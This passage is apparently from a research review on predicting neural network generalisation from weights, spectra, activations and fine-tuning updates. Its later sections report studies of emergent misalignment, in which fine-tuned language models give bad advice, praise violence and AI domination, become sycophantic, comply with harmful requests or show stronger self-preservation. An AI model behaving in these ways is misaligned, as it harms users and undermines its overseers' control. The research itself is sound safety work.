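Sharpness did best in the benchmarks on small image networks, but it looks less promising in larger models, which are closer to those in use. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) studied mainly transformers. Its experiments included image models trained on ImageNet and BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, the sentence-pair task on which McCoy, Min and Linzen trained their 100 copies. The sharpness measures were corrected for rescaling of the weights. Sharpness tended to correlate with training settings such as the learning rate rather than with generalisation, and in several cases the sharper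 models had lower out-of-distribution error.

In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023) measured how models respond to altered inputs instead of examining their weights. They made several altered versions of each test input and calculated the share that received the model's most common label. If the model labels seven out of ten versions of a film review "positive" and three "negative", the score is 0.7. Across more than 4,600 models for images and text, this score correlated strongly with out-of-distribution accuracy, while norm-based measures had correlations of zero or below.

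The method needs examples of inputs from the new setting, which can be unlabelled, and a suitable way to alter them. Developers therefore cannot use it if they do not know what kinds of input the model will receive.

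## Diagnosing networks from the spectrum of their weights

The more successful measures in these benchmarks need data as well as weights, and someone who downloads a published model may have no suitable data. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney claim that the weights alone are enough to judge how good a model is. According to their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, successful training leaves a recognisable pattern in the spectrum of each layer's weights.

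### From a weight matrix to alpha

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, describe the method, which Martin's free software WeightWatcher carries out. It takes a layer's weight matrix $W$, with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, and forms the correlation matrix

$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^\top W$$

The spectrum is the set of $M$ eigenvalues of $X$, which measure how strongly the layer responds to its input in $M$ different directions.

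The eigenvalues carry information that the norm lacks. Compare these two matrices:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ both have a norm of 2. Leaving out the factor $1/N$, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0 for $W_1$, and 2 and 2 for $W_2$. The first layer outputs the sum of its two inputs twice and loses their difference, while the second outputs both the sum and the difference. The eigenvalues always add up to the squared norm, so the norm determines their total but not how that total is divided among them.

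A real layer has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues. If its weights are independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, as they are before training, nearly all the eigenvalues fall in a band with the edges

$$\lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{M/N}\right)^2$$

For a variance of 1 and four times as many rows as columns, the band runs from 0.25 to 2.25. Training usually pushes some eigenvalues far above it. WeightWatcher fits a power law to this upper tail, in which the density of eigenvalues of size $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, because doubling $\lambda$ divides the density by 4 when $\alpha$ is 2 and by 16 when $\alpha$ is 4.

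Martin and Mahoney interpret a heavy tail as a sign that the layer has captured correlations in the data at many scales. In later versions of the theory, an alpha of 2 is ideal, values above about 6 indicate a layer that is still close to random, and values below 2 indicate overfitting.

Multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten makes every eigenvalue 100 times as large but leaves alpha unchanged, so alpha avoids the norm's simplest rescaling problem. However, rescaling weights between layers can change alpha without changing the function a relu network computes. For example, tripling the weights into the first neuron of $W_2$ and dividing the weights out of it by 3 keeps the function the same but changes the eigenvalues from 2 and 2 to 18 and 2.

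### Ranking published models

Martin and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2021) compared several measures with the reported accuracy of hundreds of published models, looking most closely at four series of image classifiers. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between accuracy and two of the measures. The first is the logarithm of each layer's L2 norm, averaged over layers. The second, weighted alpha, is each layer's alpha times the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, also averaged over layers.

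| Series | Models | L2 norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

These correlations are very strong, but the models within a series differ mainly in depth. In the three series the researchers examined layer by layer, the shallowest model was the least accurate and the deepest was the most accurate, so counting layers would probably have given much the same ranking. The plain norm also ranked two of the series perfectly. Alpha without the size factor ranked models within a series less well. The researchers advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

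The wider comparison covers 108 models out of more than 400. It includes an architecture only if there were at least five models of it and the measures rose with test error, as the theory predicts. Because the comparison leaves out architectures where the relationship ran the other way, it is a poor guide to how often the method works.

The best evidence for alpha itself comes from two early OpenAI language models, GPT and GPT2-small. They have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better data. GPT had the smaller average log norm, 1.64 against 2.04, which would wrongly suggest it was the better model. Alpha reached 12 in some layers of GPT but never exceeded 6 in GPT2-small. However, this is a single pair of models, and alpha barely differed among the larger versions of GPT2, averaging 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 for the medium, large and extra-large models.

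Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), including Mahoney, repeated the image comparison in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. On the old weights of the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models, weighted alpha had a rank correlation of −0.87 with accuracy. On the weights available in May 2026 from torchvision, a standard library of image models, the correlation across a larger set of architectures was 0.53, so higher values now went with better accuracy. Within the ResNet family, it weakened from −1.00 to −0.20. The L2 norm's correlation with accuracy also changed sign, from −0.88 to 0.54 overall. The correlation for alpha alone was in the wrong direction on both the old weights (0.54) and the new ones (0.58).

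Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned the newer weights so heavily that the layers have become over-regularised. If so, training methods can change what the measure means, and someone who has only the weights cannot correct for that.

They propose a replacement that uses only the last layer. Apart from a constant, it is half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. For eigenvalues of 18 and 2, the two means are 10 and 6. Lower values went with higher accuracy on the current image models, with a correlation of −0.71. That figure excludes vision transformers and networks that use dropout just before the last layer, because the measure failed in both groups. The correlations were −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models, but neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which for six models requires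 a rank correlation of about 0.89 in magnitude. The measure is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so heavier tails do not simply give a better score.

### Late collapse after grokking

Following one network through training removes the differences in depth and architecture that complicate these rankings. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) followed a three-layer network trained on 1,000 images from Liu and colleagues' handwritten-digit task. They multiplied the initial weights by 8, used no weight decay and trained for 10 million steps. Enlarging the weights makes the set-up rather artificial. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the known examples of grokking outside algorithmic tasks depend on it.

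Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse "anti-grokking". *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* added a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% in the grokking phase and 68% after the collapse. Both networks still scored well above chance, which is 10% on the digits and under 1% on the addition, although Prakash and Martin describe the collapse as a return to chance.

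In the digit network, the L2 norm kept growing as test accuracy rose and then fell, so its growth did not indicate the turning point. In a variant with initial weights multiplied by 4, the norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 in the collapse. The norm distinguished the collapse in that case, but someone with a single network would not know what value is too high. Prakash and Martin argue that alpha has an advantage here because the theory gives a fixed threshold of 2.

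| Average alpha | Before grokking | Grokking | After collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition transformer | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Alpha fell below 2 in the digit network, as predicted, but in the transformer it rose again, almost to its value before grokking. Alpha alone therefore could not distinguish a collapsed transformer from one that had not yet generalised. Prakash and Martin attribute the fall to overfitting and the rise to forgetting, and warn that the power-law fits in the collapsed transformer may be unreliable. The theory becomes harder to refute if both a fall and a rise in alpha count as warnings.

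The two papers also differ on timing. In the 2025 paper, alpha drops below 2 before and during the fall in test accuracy, while in the 2026 paper it drops just after the fall. If the 2026 paper is right, alpha can confirm a collapse but not predict it.

The 2026 paper relies more on "correlation traps". To find them, WeightWatcher randomly shuffles the entries of a weight matrix to destroy any correlations between them. The eigenvalues should then fall in the band for random weights, and any that still lie far above it count as traps. Shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the weights, so a few extremely large weights can produce a trap. In the first layer of the collapsed digit network, one weight had reached about −14.8, while most were near zero.

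None of the transformer's eight weight matrices had traps before or during grokking, but each had three to seven after the collapse. In the digit network, the first layer averaged 7.5 traps after the collapse and the second averaged one. The earlier paper lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy, while the later paper lists none. If the earlier count is right, the second layer had as many traps at peak accuracy as after the collapse.

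Traps also appeared in a digit network trained with weight decay, two in the first layer and one in the second, but its test accuracy stayed close to its peak. A trap may therefore be a reason to check a network, but it does not show that the network has stopped generalising.

*Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026), by another group, reports the first part of the pattern on modular addition, where alpha fell towards 2 after the network had fitted its training data. The optimiser was shrinking the weight norm during the same period, so the result doesn't show that alpha provides any information beyond the norm.

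*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* applies the same thresholds to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. Both had an unusual number of layers with alpha below 2, and the paper also mentions traps. Prakash and Martin suggest that these anomalies may harm the models in unpredictable ways, but they did not test either model for failures. They say in their limitations section that the relationship between alpha and performance can depend on the context.

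### Tests by other researchers

The most informative independent test varied data quality and training settings separately. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) first trained networks on handwritten digits after replacing between 0% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. Across 21 noise levels, alpha in a middle layer predicted 98.4% of the variation in test accuracy, while the L2 norm predicted 4.4%. Loftus then kept the labels correct and trained networks with 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. In this second test, alpha predicted 16.7% of the variation and the L2 norm predicted 21.9%.

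The two results are consistent. A network that memorises random labels has to store many unrelated facts, which changes the shape of its spectrum. Networks trained on correct labels all learn much the same thing, and their test accuracies ranged only from 91.1% to 98.6%. Loftus concludes that alpha is good at detecting corrupted training data but is not a general predictor of generalisation. Alpha also changed by about 25% in a typical network when the cut-off for the tail moved from the 70th to the 95th percentile of eigenvalues.

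*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports a clear counterexample from models that used DyT, a function that keeps activations within bounds, in place of layer normalisation. In the largest model, 92.2% of layers had an alpha below 6 with DyT, compared with 63.6% in the standard version. This would usually indicate a healthier model, but validation loss was 27.9% higher with DyT.

In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) asked whether spectra can show how much a network reveals about its training data. They trained 44 networks on small photographs and 44 on a table of numerical data. They then ran a membership inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to guess whether a given record was in its training set. The attack required training 64 more models for comparison, so a measure that needs only the weights would save a lot of computation.

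Stable rank, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest, was the best predictor of the attack's overall success. It is 1 for $W_1$ and 2 for $W_2$.

| Rank correlation with the attack's success | Photographs | Table data |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 |

Preen and Smith point out that stable rank may mostly reflect capacity, because larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank. They did not compare it with the number of weights, which would show whether the spectrum helps predict generalisation beyond what network size already predicts. They also did not test their fitted predictors on held-out networks.

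Alpha correlated more consistently with a stricter score, the share of training records the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only one in 1,000 other records. The correlations were −0.36 and −0.37, so networks with heavier tails tended to leak more. The spectral measures did not track generalisation as the theory suggests. Higher stable rank, which the theory associates with weaker regularisation, went with higher test accuracy on both data sets. A norm that incorporates alpha correlated with test accuracy at −0.22 on one data set and 0.44 on the other.

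Simple statistics of a network's weights can predict its accuracy without any theory of spectra. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes predictors that learned from such statistics in a collection of 120,000 small image classifiers and explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. Like Li and colleagues' forecasts for bracket classifiers, this approach needs many similar networks whose results are already known.

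### Accuracy on familiar data and the choice of rule

These studies compare spectra with test accuracy, benchmark scores, loss or privacy leakage. None of them tests whether a spectrum can predict which rule a network follows out of distribution. *PALM* (2026) concerns distribution shift, but it uses WeightWatcher only to describe layers. It also treats values near 2 in a transformer as a sign of saturated learning, whereas Martin and Mahoney would consider them ideal.

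A direct test would compute alpha for networks that have equal in-distribution accuracy but have learned different rules, such as Qin and colleagues' question-formation transformers. Loftus's second experiment gives some reason to expect a weak result, since alpha was not very informative about networks that had all learned their task well.

A warning from the spectrum would not reveal what rule a network has learned. In the collapsed addition transformer, traps indicated that something had changed, but Prakash and Martin had to run the model on every pair of numbers to find out what it was computing. Averaged over all the sums, it still gave the correct answer the highest score, even though it got about 40% of the test sums wrong.

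## Forecasting language models from internal features and fine-tuning updates

Some studies of language models examine the internal steps that produce a model's answers, or the change that fine-tuning makes to its weights, rather than the spectrum of the finished weights. Several of the resulting forecasts are good, but most require something besides the finished model, such as the unfamiliar inputs themselves or results from similar models.

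### Checking how a model reached its answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a language model's individual answers are correct. They find the internal variables that cause the model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then check whether it uses the same variables on altered inputs. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on five tasks.

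| Task | What the model has to do | How the researchers altered the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated names (IOI) | Give the name that occurs only once in a sentence | Chinese names, reworded instructions |
| Price range (PriceTag) | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Another currency symbol, typing errors |
| Cities (RAVEL) | Name the country a city is in | Another language, examples from a single country |
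| Exam questions (MMLU) | Choose the right option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or an extra option stating that the answer is A |
| Harry Potter (UnlearnHP) | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books | Longer passages, reworded questions |

The price-range task illustrates counterfactual simulation, their main method. A familiar prompt includes an item's price and a question about whether it falls between two dollar amounts.

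1. Describe the task as a small causal model. One variable records whether the price is above the lower bound, and another whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" only if both are true.
2. Find each variable in the network. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly, copy part of its activations from one run into the other, and search for the part that changes the answer as the causal model predicts. Huang and colleagues found the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.
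3. Run the model on an altered prompt. Suppose it asks whether an item at 7 lira costs between 5 and 9 lira, and the model answers "yes". If the model used its normal method, both checks must have come out true.
4. Copy one check into a familiar prompt with a known answer. For a range of $8 to $12 and an item at $6, the model normally answers "no", because only the lower-bound check fails. With the lower-bound check from the lira prompt in its place, the answer should become "yes".
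5. Repeat this with other familiar prompts and with the upper-bound check. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer. A low score suggests that the model did not reach its answer about the lira in the usual way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Value probing uses the same variables but takes less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier, which separates groups with a flat boundary, on activations from familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. The classifier learns to read from the activations whether a check came out true or false. The score for an altered prompt is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. If it gives "true" a probability of 0.98, the activations look like those of a familiar prompt, but if it gives 0.55, they lie near the boundary and the model's answer is suspect.

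Huang and colleagues compared both methods with two kinds of baseline, confidence scores and correctness probes. Confidence scores use the probability that the model assigns to its own output. Correctness probes are linear classifiers trained on examples of right and wrong answers. They use activations chosen without regard to their causal role, such as those at the last prompt token.

The measure of success was AUC-ROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results on the price-range task:

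| Method | Familiar prompts | Another currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens of the output | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Correctness probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

Of these methods, the correctness probe did best on in-distribution prompts but worst when the currency symbol changed, so in-distribution results would have been a poor guide to choosing a method for the altered prompts. Across the five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of altered input and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines.

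Counterfactual simulation had the largest advantage over confidence scores where the model was least accurate. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two examples from a single country. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time and confidence scores had an AUC-ROC of 0.90. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC-ROC of confidence scores fell to 0.69, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

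The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. After the change of currency symbol, the model was still right 91% of the time. At that accuracy, a score that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would flag 72 of the 90 wrong answers in every 1,000, but also 182 of the 910 right ones, so most flags would be false alarms.

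Both methods require running the model on the new inputs, but they work without the correct answers. They therefore suit an investigator who has unfamiliar prompts and no time to grade the model's responses. Like the invariance score of Ng and colleagues, they do not help with kinds of input that nobody has thought to collect.

They also assume that the method that produces correct answers on familiar inputs is the right one for new inputs. This assumption holds in Huang and colleagues' experiments because they chose alterations that leave the task unchanged. It fails for a question-formation network that has learned to move the first auxiliary. Such a network may use the same internal steps on the OOD questions as on the training questions, and counterfactual simulation would then give its wrong answers high scores.

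Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour, but Li and colleagues found attention heads that predict a rule even though they work against it. The first study predicts whether one model's answers are correct, while the second predicts the rules that many models follow. A causal role also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Huang and colleagues report that some early-layer activations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

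### A forecast made before training

Another measurement uses the model before fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took facts that a model already knew, such as the continent each city is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on the labels for some cities, without explaining the scheme, and tested whether it labelled others correctly. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" can label Munich correctly only by using what it knows about continents.

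Before this fine-tuning, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations for each city. They did this for 70 relations in eleven open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on the held-out labels.

Every model learned its training labels perfectly, so the forecast could not have come from training accuracy. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after adjusting for how well the model could recall the original facts, the numbers of answers and training examples, and how often the subjects occur in pretraining text. The classifier also helped explain mistakes. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the wrong label, that label often corresponded to a continent the classifier had ranked highly for Munich.

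This is strong evidence that activations can predict generalisation before it happens. But the held-out cities are the same kind of input as the training cities, so the test is essentially in-distribution. The correlation is also across different relations within one model, so it does not show which of two equally accurate models has learned the rule a developer wants.

### A broad solution and a narrow one

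In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training data fit both a rule that applies only to code and a rule that applies everywhere, and the model had learned something close to the second. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected this result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

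Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why training tends to produce the broad rule rather than the narrow one. They fine-tuned a 48-layer model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones, including praise for violence and AI domination.

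Comparing the two rules required a model that had learned only the narrow one. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not produce one. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with a smaller share it learned neither rule properly.

They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{other}}$$

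$L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. $D_{\text{other}}$ measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original model's on questions about subjects such as finance, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
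| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty has to be strong enough. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but did when the researchers scaled up the change from fine-tuning. Those models had learned the broad rule, but too weakly for it to affect their answers before the scaling.

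Soligo and colleagues then compared the broad and narrow solutions in three types of fine-tuning. The simplest adds one trained vector to the activations at the middle layer. The other two use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

Here $A$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $B$ a short, wide one. At rank 1, $A$ is a single column and $B$ a single row. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, this means training 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million.

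To compare efficiency, the researchers multiplied each finished update by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each resulting norm. The narrow solution usually reached its lowest loss at a larger norm than the broad solution did, and that loss was still higher than the broad solution's.

Another concerned stability. They replaced an update $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

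where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. If $y$ is as long as $x$, the norm stays the same and only the direction changes. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, the new update is $0.8x + 0.6y$. At every level of noise, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one.

This resembles a test of sharpness, and researchers usually hope that solutions with low sharpness generalise well. Here the less sharp solution generalised from the training data to more kinds of question, an outcome a developer would want to avoid.

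The researchers also started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The model became broadly misaligned again. When they instead added the penalty while training a broadly misaligned model, it eventually learned the narrow solution. The same model can therefore learn either solution, but it keeps the narrow one during further training only if the penalty remains.

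### Why the broad solution fits better

Readers of an online account of this work asked why a broadly misaligned model would be better at giving bad medical advice. One commenter wrote that a broad rule may be simpler, but found it surprising that such a rule also fits the medical data more closely.

Turner, who led the work with Soligo, suggested that the narrow rule requires a filter that detects medical questions, and that occasional failures of this filter add a lot to the training loss. The loss for a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so the loss is very large when $p$ is close to zero.

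For example, suppose the broad model always gives the bad advice a probability of 0.80, for a loss of $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$. The narrow model gives it 0.90 when the filter works, which is 95% of the time, and 0.01 when it fails. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is also higher, at $0.95 \times 0.105 + 0.05 \times 4.605 \approx 0.33$.

The first commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. If in doubt, a model could treat a question as medical, and this would not lead it to praise dictators.

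Another commenter replied that the filter does not have to fail outright. Suppose a narrow model gives bad advice only on medical questions, and it gets a question about jaw pain, which could be medical or dental. If the model assigns a 95% probability to the question being medical, it has to lower the probability of a bad answer accordingly, while a broadly misaligned model does not. On this account, the narrow model should assign a lower probability to bad advice when a question looks less medical. That would be easy to check, but neither Turner nor the commenters reported a test, and Turner did not claim the explanation was established.

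A third commenter found the difference in loss unsurprising because the narrow model had to satisfy an extra penalty as well as fit the medical data, and adding a second objective usually makes a model worse at the first. This objection considerably weakens the comparison of losses. It applies less to the experiment in which the researchers removed the penalty. The model could then have found a better version of the narrow rule, but it moved to the broad one.

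None of these explanations shows why the model represents bad medical advice and praise for violence as one concept. In the same discussion, Soligo agreed that misalignment generalises at a higher level than people would expect, but left the reason open. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining (2026)* offers part of an answer. It reports that activation directions corresponding to character traits form early in pretraining, and that these early directions still steer the model after all later training. Fine-tuning on bad advice may therefore strengthen an existing direction, which takes a smaller change than learning to treat medicine differently from everything else.

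### Why the size of an update is not a gauge

Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution had the smaller norm by comparing two solutions whose behaviour they already knew, using the same model, data and type of update. An investigator with only one finished model has no second norm to compare, and so cannot tell whether its norm is small enough to indicate a broad solution.

Suppose the broad solution reaches its lowest loss at a norm of 8 and the narrow one at 12. An update with a norm of 10 could be a broad solution trained for longer than necessary or a narrow one whose training stopped early. The norm also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the rank of the update. The update also doesn't determine the norms of the two LoRA matrices, since doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves $AB$ unchanged.

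The competing circuits in grokking raised the same difficulty, because a forecast depends on how large the weights must be to implement each rule. Soligo and colleagues measured this for their two rules, but they first had to think of the narrow rule, devise a penalty that made a model learn it, and test both models on general questions.

In a 2025 talk with the same title as the paper, Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not validate the measures for prediction. To test the measures properly, researchers would calculate the efficiency and stability of competing solutions for new data sets, predict which one training will produce, and only then train the models.

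The direction of the change may be more useful than its size. Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment by comparing a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports were very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing the direction found in one model also made the others behave better. An investigator could look for this direction in a new fine-tune of the same model, but only after someone has produced and tested a misaligned one.

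*An Emergent Mirage (2026)* found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. Its experiments also induced emergent misalignment, but the effect was very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers then noticed that the responses in the data sets differed in length. When they equalised the lengths, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

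### Weight decay and the spread of unsafe advice

If the size of an update determined how widely a behaviour spreads, changing the weight decay should change the spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of weight decay and other training settings on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others. They did the same for sycophancy, which is excessive flattery or agreement.

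The two rates followed a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{ID}})$$

Here $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the rate on the subject of the training data and $p_{\text{OOD}}$ is the rate on another subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a rate of 50% on medical questions would predict 31% on another subject, and 84% would predict 50%.

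For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families lay close to one line. To test whether the line could predict a new model's rates, Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out, fitted the line to the rest, and predicted the missing model's rates. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. The method uses only behaviour, not internal measurements, but it requires other models whose rates on both subjects are known.

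Weight decay moved a model along the line but changed the line's slope little. For the largest model, the slope $\beta$ changed by at most 0.13 between decay settings for any pair of subjects. Stronger regularisation therefore reduced unsafe advice in other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of it during training. This agrees with the clamping experiments on grokking, where the norm affected when a network learned to add but not what it learned.

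The position of the update in the network mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers, unsafe advice spread from medical to do-it-yourself questions with a slope of 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Two updates with the same norm and the same rate of unsafe medical advice could therefore differ in how much the unsafe advice spreads to other subjects, because they lie in different layers.

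Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training loss is also informative. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with many different learning schedules, hoping some would produce a less harmful model. Runs with lower loss were generally more misaligned, and the correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful topics. When a run had both lower loss and better alignment than another, its alignment was at most 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Any internal indicator of emergent misalignment would have to improve on this baseline, which is already available from training.

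They also tried to forecast which questions would bring out the most harmful answers. The model's activations on the questions before the harmful fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in its alignment scores afterwards. But the statistical model had to learn this relationship from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so the method still requires testing the fine-tuned model on some questions.

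### How training one trait changes others

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of forecast in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. For each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and concern for the user, they fine-tuned three language models on 50 demonstrations of the trait and measured how far the other traits shifted. They call this shift spillover.

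Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training a model to claim that it is sentient strengthened its tendency towards self-preservation. On average, traits that training did not target shifted about a quarter as far as the trait it did.

The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured spillover from fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
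|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait in a system prompt | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data that target no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
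| Forecasts by the fine-tuned models' original versions | 0.24 |

Running the same experiment on other models gives the best forecast. This may work partly because the demonstrations were the same for every model. A text written to show cooperation also contains hints of other traits, and Hunter and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of these hints from how a model generalises. Claude Opus 5.5 had a harder task because it saw descriptions of the traits and the test questions but no results.

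The 0.58 figure for fine-tuning on other traits means that much of the spillover has little to do with the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues call this common shift "drift". In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, drift pointed strongly towards the version from before its developers trained it as an assistant. Almost any fine-tuning seems to undo some of that training.

Using a system prompt is probably the most practical of these forecasting methods, because it requires no training. A developer can instruct a model to be cooperative, measure its other traits and get a rough idea of what fine-tuning would do. Hunter and colleagues trained each combination of model, method and trait only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary with the random seed.

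They also looked for the same patterns in activations, using an earlier set of traits and a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base. For each of 24 fine-tuned versions, they averaged the change in activations at one late layer over 50 neutral prompts, which gave one direction per trait. If the directions matched behaviour, traits that move together should have similar directions, and traits that behave as opposites should have opposite ones.

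All 276 pairs of directions had a positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84, mainly because every fine-tuned version shared a change that made up about half the length of each direction. After the researchers removed this shared part, the directions of opposite traits, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, were no further apart than those of random pairs. Of six groups of traits that changed together in behaviour, only one, related to empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

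The activation analysis therefore supports drift to some extent but helps little with forecasting. Hunter and colleagues got consistent results at two earlier layers, but they did not use the directions to predict spillover, and they recorded activations only on neutral prompts. In these measurements, it was much easier to tell from the activations that a model had been fine-tuned than to tell which of its traits had changed.

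## What this means for evaluating a model without testing it

Hunter and colleagues' best forecast of a model's traits came from training other models, while a weight norm can be computed from the model's weights alone. Both are ways to judge a model without testing it on the inputs that matter, but they provide very different evidence.

### Four kinds of access

The table separates cases by what an investigator has available. A sibling is another model of similar design and training that someone has already tested on the new inputs.

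| Access | What the investigator can use | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Norms and spectra | This layer is unusual compared with the same layer in other models |
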